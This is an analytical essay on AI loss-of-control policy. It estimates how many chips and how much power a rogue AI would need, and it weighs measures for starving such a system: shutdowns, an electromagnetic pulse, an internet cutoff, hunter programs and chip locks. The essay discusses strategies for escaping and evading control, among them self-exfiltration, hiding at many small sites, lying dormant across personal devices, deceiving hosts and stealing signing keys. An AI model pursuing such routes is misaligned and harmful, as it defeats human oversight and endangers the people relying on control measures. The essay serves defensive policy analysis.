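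In 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, analysed how AI systems might copy themselves and operate outside human control. The question was largely hypothetical then. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR has since studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In METR's judgement, agents already at work there could perhaps have set up a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of AI agents that operates by itself without any person knowing, and might have had a reason to try.

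### The world's stock of AI chips

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so researchers count them in a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, uses the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total AI chip sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The actual number of chips, which included slower old ones and faster new ones, was coincidentally also about 20 million. Installation takes time, so perhaps 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running.

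That total is already out of date. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A chart from Voronoi, a data-graphics site, shows sales of 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that growth rate, chip makers would sell another 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to 53 million. Jason Li, also of Epoch AI, found in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 20 million would become 52 million in a year.

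These two estimates agree partly because both use Epoch AI's sales data, and most of Epoch's figures for particular chips could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. So a reasonable round number for the end of 2026 is 50 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 40 million are running.

Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If those shares still hold, about 14 million H100-equivalents belong to other owners, and about 14 million are outside the United States.

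### Storing a copy

A trained model is a file of parameters. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters and is an open-weight model, meaning its developer published the file for anyone to download. Suppose a strong open-weight model in late 2026 has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable disk. The companies with the best closed models keep their sizes secret, but a model five times as large would still need only a few disks.

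A stored copy of a rogue AI uses no AI chips, and no electricity while the disk is switched off. Its critical requirement in the formula for the denial threshold is therefore zero, so the threshold is 100 per cent. The copy would survive even if an attacker destroyed every AI chip in the world, but it could do nothing until someone loaded it onto working chips.

### Running copies

To run a model at a useful speed, its operator has to keep all the parameters in the fast memory attached to the chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the H100 and 180 for the newer B200. A terabyte of parameters would fill twelve and a half H100s, and the text the model is working on takes up more memory. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be enough, as would one server with eight B200s. A closed model of five trillion parameters would need about 32 B200s,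 or 70 to 80 H100s.

Epoch AI uses a price of $25,000 per H100, so sixteen cost about $400,000. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 in a data centre draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. Sixteen draw about 23 kilowatts, roughly as much as 18 American homes.

Renting is cheaper at first. The same source estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour per H100-equivalent in 2024. Rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, so $2.50 is a plausible price now. At that price, renting 16 H100s would cost about $350,000 a year.

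Once the parameters are in memory, the same chips can work on many tasks at once, so the number of agents is a better measure than the number of loaded models. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best current models, or billions using cheaper ones. They based this on memory shipments from 2025 to 2027. If sales keep growing at the current rate, chip makers will sell about 130 million H100-equivalents in those three years. That works out at very roughly one agent per H100-equivalent for the best models, and ten or more for the cheaper ones.

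By that estimate, 1,000 H100-equivalents would run about 1,000 of the best current agents, though the true number could be several times higher or lower. Running day and night, the agents would work as many hours as 4,200 people on a 40-hour week. Nobody has a good general way to convert hours of an agent's work into hours of a person's.

The H100-equivalent is also a poor unit for this purpose, because it measures only arithmetic. Li (2026), in *Inference Performance Index*, argues that how fast chips run models also depends on their memory and the links between them. Nvidia reports that its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200, using DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. That is a best case from the company that sells the chips, although the benchmark comes from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. In arithmetic alone, Nvidia's latest generation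 does less than twice as much per megawatt as the H200. A thousand H100-equivalents could therefore run very different numbers of agents, depending on the chips.

### Improving at the pace of a leading laboratory

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the most compute of the leading laboratories in December 2025, at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic used about 1.2 million, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was fifth with about 0.6 million. OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and the laboratories' fleets have grown a great deal since. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. For OpenAI, that implies roughly another fourfold increase, to about 7 million H100-equivalents.

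A rogue AI would not need all of that to match OpenAI's research, because it would not have a billion users to serve. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training new models. If the split is still the same, research uses about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill five sites the size of the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI listed that campus in 2026 as the largest known AI data centre, with 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion.

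A single training run needs far less. The largest that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for the Grok 4 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 can do at most 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At a third of that speed, it does about 5 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so 100,000 H100s could repeat the run in that time. It would take 200,000 if the developer used 16-bit numbers. But repeating a run only reproduces a known result, and a system trying to improve itself would also have to run many experiments. Experiments to find out what to do next took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

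A rogue AI with fewer than 3.5 million H100-equivalents could still improve. As with Chinese developers, having less compute would mainly delay it. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as assumed for those developers, a system with 35,000 H100-equivalents, a hundredth of OpenAI's research fleet, would be about two years behind OpenAI, and further behind if it had to discover new methods by itself.

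### Shares and thresholds

The table compares each requirement with a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents. Costs are based on $2.50 an hour, except in the last row, where the cost is half of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. OpenAI's fleet was much smaller at the start of the year, so a full year at its current size would cost more.

| Requirement | H100-equivalents | Electricity | Cost | Share of world stock | Denial threshold |
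|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store a copy | 0 | almost none | one disk | 0 | 100% |
| Run one strong open-weight model | 16 | 23 kW | $350,000 a year | 0.00003% | 99.99997% |
| Run about 1,000 of the best agents | 1,000 | 1 MW | $22 million a year | 0.002% | 99.998% |
| Repeat the largest known training run | 100,000 | 100 MW | $540 million for three months | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Match OpenAI's research | 3.5 million | about 3 GW | at least $25 billion a year | 7% | 93% |

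The highest threshold in the earlier cases was about 94 per cent, for the imported chips in Russian missiles. The threshold for keeping a rogue AI from matching OpenAI's research is almost the same, while the threshold for keeping it from running 1,000 agents is much closer to 100 per cent. Thresholds this high are easier to compare by how much the attacker could leave intact. The attacker could leave at most one H100-equivalent in 14 to keep the AI from matching OpenAI's research, and at most one in 50,000 to keep it from running 1,000 agents.

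The five largest owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, have 71 per cent of the world's compute, which is below even the lowest threshold in the table. If they switched off every AI chip they own, the remaining 14 million H100-equivalents would still be four times what OpenAI's research needs.

The small requirements are also far below the uncertainty in estimates of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The gap between those figures is more than a thousand times what 1,000 agents would need.

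All these thresholds generously assume that a rogue AI could use any chip that remained. A country at war controls most of its own supplies, but the world's AI chips belong to companies and governments that use them for other things. S in the formula should therefore be the supply that the AI could actually obtain, and nobody knows how large that is. If it were 1 per cent of the world's stock, or 500,000 H100-equivalents, the thresholds would be quite different.

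| H100-equivalents needed | Threshold if the whole stock is open to it | Threshold if 1% is open to it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.99997% | 99.997% |
| 1,000 | 99.998% | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | 99.8% | 80% |
| 3.5 million | 93% | none: needs exceed supply |

The assumption about access hardly affects the small requirements. A system that needed only to keep a thousand agents running would have a threshold of 99.8 per cent even with access to 1 per cent of the world's chips. For research on OpenAI's scale, the assumption determines whether the system has enough chips at all. With access to 1 per cent, it would have only a seventh of what it needed, even before anyone tried to deny it any.

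### How the requirements are changing

The compute needed for a given ability falls quickly. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall may come from cheaper hardware, or from competition that cuts suppliers' profit margins, rather than from needing fewer chips. Cheaper hardware explains little of even a ninefold fall, because the computation a dollar buys grows by only about a third each year. Allowing for some effect from competition, a cautious guess is that the number of chips needed falls fivefold each year.

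The hardware has also become better suited to running agents. Jason Li found that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of that power could therefore run nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

New abilities also spread quickly to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that these models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. The requirements of strong open-weight models are therefore a fair guide to what the abilities of the best closed models will need a few months later.

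The compute needed to keep up with a leading laboratory is rising because the laboratories keep buying more. The next table starts from the 2026 estimates, assuming that the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and OpenAI's compute fourfold, and that the number of chips needed for a fixed ability falls by 80% each year.

| End of year | World stock, H100-equivalents | Needed for 1,000 agents of 2026 quality | Threshold | Needed to match OpenAI's research | Threshold |
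|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 million | 1,000 | 99.998% | 3.5 million | 93% |
| 2027 | 130 million | 200 | 99.9998% | 14 million | 89% |
| 2028 | 340 million | 40 | 99.99999% | 56 million | 83% |

A rogue AI that only has to keep today's abilities therefore becomes harder to starve each year, while one that has to keep up with the leading systems becomes somewhat easier to starve. The first trend probably matters less than it seems, because the danger from a fixed level of ability depends on how well everyone else can respond. A thousand agents of 2026 quality may not be much of a threat in 2028, when companies and governments have better ones.

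The second trend can't continue for long. If it did, OpenAI's research and user services would together take up a third of the world's compute by the end of 2028. Epoch AI points out that companies are already spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, almost 1 per cent of the world's output. Once the leading laboratories use most of the available compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

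### What the chips depend on

Each chip needs a fixed amount of power, so chips and electricity fit Leontief's fixed proportions. A system with 1,000 chips and enough power for 500 can run only 500 at full speed. A megawatt is tiny by the standards of a national grid, though it has to reach the chips. The 5 or 6 gigawatts that OpenAI uses in total would take the full output of several large power stations.

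A rogue AI would need a constant supply of electricity, but its chips would last for years. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. A system with 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to replace between 170 and 330 of them in an average year, about 0.001 per cent of the 33 million that chip makers are selling in 2026. If all production stopped, the system might keep running for many years, because it would need only one in 50,000 of today's chips to still work.

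A cutoff of new chips would affect a system sooner if it were trying to match a leading laboratory. Developers stop using chips for their most advanced models long before the chips wear out. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Without new chips, the system would soon be working with less efficient hardware than its rivals, unless they had lost their supply too.

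Few factories can make new chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory, which was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, and one of them weighs 165 tons. Huawei's chips come from a separate supply chain, but they made up only about 6 per cent of the total in 2025.

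The share calculation doesn't work for these factories. A thousand agents need only 0.001 per cent of the world's new chips, or a few hundred a year, which a huge industry can easily produce. Without that industry, producing them would be almost impossible, because even a few hundred chips require a complete factory, with its chemicals, clean water, spare parts and thousands of trained staff.

People also do most of the work of keeping the hardware running. Technicians replace failed servers, crews fuel and repair power stations, and engineers keep the chip factories working. These people need food, housing and transport, all of which a Leontief-style input-output table would count as indirect requirements for compute, along with their labour. A rogue AI would need only a few things directly as long as a human economy supplied everything required to produce them. To last for decades without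 people, it would have to replace their labour with machines, which would need their own factories, mines and power.

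## Would narrow needs make a rogue AI harder to starve?

A rogue AI would need only chips and electricity, and it could keep running on tiny quantities of both. Needing so little makes it harder to starve, because a little leakage would be enough to supply it. But needing only a few kinds of goods should make it easier to starve, because if it lost one of them, it would have little to use instead.

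People with type 1 diabetes have narrow needs in both senses. A year's supply of insulin fits in a shoebox, so a blockade could not easily keep it from any particular patient. But a patient who gets none soon dies, because nothing replaces insulin.

The denial threshold depends on how much a system needs, and it is extremely high for one that needs only 1,000 chips. The number of different things the system needs matters once an attacker has passed that threshold and the system must find a replacement or go short. A rogue AI could run on gaming cards or ordinary processors, though much more slowly, and could get power from a grid, a diesel generator or solar panels. Having few needs also leaves fewer weak points for an attacker to find. The American analysts of 1943 could search all of German industry for a product with little to spare, whereas an attacker could target only a rogue AI's chips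 and power. But the AI needs both in the same building, so cutting one power line can stop a whole site.

### What a rogue AI could endure

A government under blockade is limited by how long its people will tolerate hunger and overwork. A rogue AI would not face that limit, because AI agents don't get hungry or go on strike. If it gained control of a power grid, it could keep its own chips running and leave homes and hospitals without electricity. This would be an extreme form of the displacement effect, because the shortage would fall on the people trying to impose it. Cutting off their power would also be risky for an AI that still relied on human technicians.

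A rogue AI could also stop running and start again later, because a stored copy of a model uses nothing. A country can't go without food for a year and then carry on. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, imagines a system that splits its parameters among many people's phones and computers and leaves a small program running to follow the news. When governments seem to be relaxing their emergency measures, the program restarts the model across those devices, where it runs very slowly.

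This makes it hard to know when to stop cutting off supplies. A starving government can surrender, but a rogue AI that had gone quiet might have run out of chips or might be waiting, and nobody could easily tell which. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containment, which stops the system from acting freely, from the later work of finding and deleting what is left of it. If governments restored power and networks before finishing that work, they would face the same threat again.

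While it waits, though, a rogue AI can lose access as owners replace their devices and change their passwords, and it falls behind as other AI systems improve. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a copy that stays dormant for two years will restart with a hundredth of the leaders' effective compute, even if it recovers all its old chips. Waiting can still work for a system that only has to survive, but it may not work for one that has to win.

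The effects of a blockade on a country usually build up over the years, but for a rogue AI they could fade. Once someone finds a more efficient way to run a model, every copy can use it. If the number of chips needed for a given ability keeps falling by 80 per cent a year, a system that loses 80 per cent of its chips could regain its old strength within a year. However, large companies with plenty of chips produce most of these improvements. A starved system could adopt the methods they publish but would find few of its own.

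### A supply shared with the attacker

People trying to starve a rogue AI would be cutting off a supply they use themselves, whereas German submarines could sink ships carrying wheat to Britain without making Germans hungrier. Unless people knew which chips the AI was using, they would also have to switch off many that were doing useful work.

The cost depends heavily on which input they cut. Switching off all of the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents now running would cost about $2.4 billion a day in lost rental value, at $2.50 an hour each. That is less than 1 per cent of world output. The total loss would be larger, because some businesses would stop without the services those chips provide, but it would still be small compared with the cost of turning off the power grid, on which hospitals, water pumps and food storage depend.

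Switching off the chips is also becoming more disruptive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for managing advanced AI as a matter of national security, argues that people will come to rely on AI for their livelihoods and lose the skills to do without it, until hardly anyone dares to turn it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a dangerous process may involve several systems in different organisations, some of them supporting essential services. Shutting down the original model might then do harm without stopping the other systems.

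How long a defender can hold out in an ordinary blockade depends largely on its reserves. In a shutdown meant to starve a rogue AI, the people imposing it would need reserves too. Gruetzemacher recommends stockpiling food and medicine and preparing backup power so that people could live through a shutdown, partly because leaders would then be more willing to order one. This seems sensible, and the preparations would also help in other disasters.

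### What it could not do without

Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. That is surely true for a system that matched OpenAI's research, which would draw about 3 gigawatts, but probably not for one with sixteen H100s, which draws about as much power as 18 American homes.

A rogue AI could take advantage of this by staying small in many places. Suppose it runs at 100 hidden sites with sixteen H100s each, and a worldwide search has a 95 per cent chance of finding any given site. On average five sites survive, and the searchers have a 0.6 per cent chance of finding all 100. To have an even chance of finding them all, they would need a 99.3 per cent chance of finding each one. This assumes that finding one site doesn't make the others easier to find. But the copies would have to communicate or pay for electricity, and one mistake might expose them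 all.

The five surviving sites would have 80 chips between them, enough to run very roughly 80 of the best current agents. That isn't a large force, but it would be a serious nuisance and perhaps the start of something worse.

Hardware also wears out. Suppose a rogue AI holds 1,000 chips, a quarter of them fail each year, and it can't get any more. After five years it has about 240 left, and after a little over 14 years it has only the 16 it needs to run one strong open-weight model. So wear would eventually disable an isolated system, but far too slowly to help in an emergency.

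A rogue AI's dependence on human labour is a more serious weakness. It could hire people who didn't know what they were working for, or deceive a company into hosting it, but anyone involved might become suspicious. Gruetzemacher lists five things an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. It couldn't operate at that scale without all five, although it might survive locally with only some of them.

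A rogue AI would be even more vulnerable if it tried to win, because expanding would require more chips, more power and more contact with the outside world. Each of these would also make it easier to find. North Vietnam's army similarly needed much more fuel and ammunition once it attacked with tanks in 1972.

### Giving up growth to survive

A rogue AI with more chips than it needed to survive could shift chips from other work to survival if it lost some. Suppose it holds 100,000 H100-equivalents and uses 60,000 for research to improve itself, 39,000 to earn money and break into other computers, and 1,000 to run the agents it needs to protect and manage itself. If survival is the critical use, the denial threshold is 99 per cent of its holdings. An attack that removed 95 per cent would leave 5,000 chips, enough to keep all of those agents running if the system stopped its research and most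 of its other activities.

Germany took about a year to learn how to shift the losses from bombing onto civilian industry. A single AI system that controlled its own chips could reallocate them almost at once, because a computer can stop one program and load another in minutes. Its copies might disagree with one another if they had diverged, but that would be a much smaller obstacle than a national bureaucracy.

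Whether growth is a low-priority use depends on the system's aim. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes an AI that flees because it considers designing its own successor too risky. The successor might not share its goals, so the system would first have to solve the same alignment problem that human developers face. Such a system would lose little by giving up research, because it never intended to do much. It would also have few unnecessary uses to cut if its supplies shrank.

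Gruetzemacher raises the opposite possibility, that a system expects its developers to replace it soon and so takes large risks. Such a system can't put off growth. If it cuts research to survive an attack, it faces stronger opponents a year later, much as the German air force did after it cut pilot training. Forcing the system to choose between research and survival would help governments even if it survived, because they could use the time to improve their defences and look for the remaining copies.

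### A pulse, an internet shutdown and hunter programs

In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) looked for measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice, with worldwide effects. The imagined opponent was an AI that had spread worldwide, or was about to, and could function without human maintainers. This case is deliberately hard because the AI doesn't depend on people and the measures must work globally, which excludes cutting the power to particular data centres.

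The most drastic measure was to explode nuclear weapons in space. The resulting electromagnetic pulse induces high voltages in wires on the ground. At a peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna picks up about 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, so the same antenna inside would pick up about 50 volts. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings, so a pulse might damage the power grid more than the chips.

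Each explosion would produce at least three quarters of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 of them, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The study concludes that a pulse is probably not a workable option, which seems right. Officials could simply cut the power if they knew where the AI was, and otherwise they would be damaging their own grid in the hope of hitting sixteen chips in a well-built basement.

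Shutting down the internet would keep a rogue AI from reaching chips it didn't already hold and from moving work between sites, but it wouldn't remove any chips. In that way it resembles the bombing of Germany's railways more than the bombing of its factories. One of the three methods Vermeer considered is for the companies that run the main long-distance networks to withdraw the routes that tell data where to go, but many of those companies are probably outside the United States. Another is for the United States to try to take control of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numbers. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them American, and most lookups would fail about a day after a shutdown. But a rogue AI could avoid the lookups by storing the numbers.

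The third method is to disconnect the equipment. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchanges, and more than 600 undersea cables are in place or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private links would remain.

Even an incomplete shutdown could slow a rogue AI down, because slower connections would make it much harder to copy the model to new sites. A terabyte of parameters takes a little over two hours to copy at a gigabit a second, but about three months at a megabit a second. Existing copies could still coordinate, because text messages take up almost no capacity. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the RAND study before publication, thinks a partial shutdown would be disruptive enough to be useful, though the AI would probably go on spreading. Meanwhile, the people searching for the AI would have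 to work without the internet, as would banks, utilities and emergency services.

Vermeer thinks specialised AI programs are somewhat more likely to work, though nobody has built them. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the computers the rogue AI was using and fill the processors with useless work, which is input denial by software. "Hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue AI. It would add the force that Broadberry and Harrison think economic attack needs, because the rogue AI would have to use chips to defend itself.

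If governments gave these programs 1 per cent of the world's working AI chips, the programs would have about 400,000 H100-equivalents, 400 times as many as a rogue AI with 1,000. But a program strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might be hard to control, and safeguards might make it too weak to do so. Gruetzemacher would use such programs mainly for clearing up after containment, because they can't cut off chips or power as quickly as a direct shutdown.

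### Locks on chips

Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating advanced AI chips much like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that named each buyer, and owners would report resales. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records, with help from tamper-evident cameras. Controls could also be built into the chips. A chip can work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places, which is enough to identify the country. It could also be designed to work only if it regularly received a coded permission, or to connect only to other chips on an approved list.

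If chips needed a new permission every week, refusing to renew it would stop them within seven days without interfering with the power grid. But old chips might lack the locks that enforce this. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding them by updating the chips' built-in software, which wouldn't require redesigning the hardware, but an owner with something to hide might not install the update.

Suppose instead that every chip sold from the start of 2027 has a lock and no older one does. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, about 85 per cent of it will have locks by the end of 2028. If a quarter of the older chips fail each year, about 28 million without locks will still be working. A rogue AI would need twice as many to match OpenAI's research by then, if OpenAI's compute keeps growing fourfold a year. But it would by then need only about 40 chips to run 1,000 agents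 of 2026 quality. Locks could therefore constrain a rogue AI trying to match OpenAI within a few years, but one that needed only 1,000 such agents could avoid them for decades.

Locks also don't identify who or what is using a chip. The proposal aims mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect perfect security from it. A rogue AI might rent chips through a respectable company. It might also run inside an AI developer, a risk that METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed, and the chips there would already have every permission they needed. Whoever issued the permissions would also become an attractive target, because a rogue AI that stole the signing keys could license its own chips and perhaps shut down other people's.

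The table compares these measures with a more ordinary one, switching off the data centres of the five companies that own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. Gruetzemacher lists shutting down particular computing clusters and cloud regions as one response to a serious incident. The speeds and shares are rough estimates.

| Measure | Share of the world's AI compute it could remove | Time needed once ordered | Main cost |
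|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Unknown, and mostly through loss of power | Hours or longer, for about 150 explosions | Ruined power grids and possible nuclear war |
| Internet shutdown | None directly | About a day for web addresses, longer for cables | Severe disruption of essential services |
| Vermin and hunter programs | Only what the rogue AI holds | Unknown, as nobody has built them | Possible loss of control of the programs |
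| Switching off the five largest owners' chips | 71% | Hours, if the owners cooperate | About $1.7 billion a day in rental value |
| Refusing permission to locked chips | About 85% by the end of 2028, if every chip sold from 2027 has a lock | A week, with weekly permissions | Up to about $2 billion a day in rental value at 2026 scale, and keys that someone could steal |

If the AI could use any chip, none of these measures would reliably reach the 99.998 per cent needed to stop 1,000 agents. Switching off the largest owners' chips would still be very effective against a system running on them, and would cost far less than a pulse or an internet shutdown.

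### Acting in time

Officials might lose more time deciding what to do than doing it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players acted as senior American security officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

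Many players wanted to shut down the systems at risk but doubted that the United States could do it on a large scale. They asked for a list of what to unplug. They also saw that the right response depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they would have to prepare for war, but if it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help to secure networks, and it would be very hard to do both.

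About a third of the 50 players were current or former government officials, so their uncertainty may reflect the state of real preparations. The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, or how well a response would work, because its designers decided beforehand that the agents would spread.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that AI companies and governments had no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response to a loss of control. It warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices, and it recommends tracking compute. A simple calculation supports the warning. A rogue AI that started with 1,000 chips would have fewer than 1,200 after a week if it doubled its holdings every month, but 128,000 if it doubled them every day.

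A system that improved itself within days would be much harder to starve. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. They suggest that even a tenfold increase in the overall speed of research would fit a decade of progress into a year. If research went 100 times as fast, three years' progress would take about eleven days, after which 1,000 agents might need only eight chips. That estimate is probably too extreme, because past improvements depended on a growing supply of chips for experiments, and chip factories take far longer than eleven days to build.

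For the same reason, export controls and worn-out hardware would not matter to a system that improved this fast. It would have to use existing chips. If research still required large experiments, the system would probably need a big data centre at first, most likely its developer's own. The early days would then be the best time to stop it, because one company could cut the power to nearly all of its chips. Gruetzemacher describes a similar short period after a capable system escapes, when it still depends on identifiable computers and has not yet spread. If the system needed few experiments, or hid its progress until it had copied itself elsewhere, the chance to stop it might pass before anyone noticed.

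*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to a separate RAND paper on protecting infrastructure from a superintelligent AI, objects that such a system would improve faster than people could build better defences. It estimates that the repeated security checks RAND recommends could take years, which would be too slow even if AI improved at a moderate pace.

Hendrycks and colleagues would rather act before a system escapes. They expect rival states to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to lose control or give one country dominance, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking data centres or their power stations. Cutting off a project at a few known sites is easier than cutting off an AI that has already spread. But states would have to judge the danger correctly from outside, and a mistaken attack could start a war.

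Automatic shutdowns could save some of the time people spend deciding. Gruetzemacher compares them to the rules that halt stock trading when prices collapse, but recommends them mainly for accidents. For an AI that is deliberately resisting control, the framework mostly relies on a series of increasingly severe steps, each of which needs approval from higher officials. Requiring approval is reasonable for power grids, where a shutdown over a false alarm could kill people. It is less convincing for AI chips, because a fast-moving hostile system would act before officials approved the next step, and a day's false alarm at a large data centre would cost mainly money.
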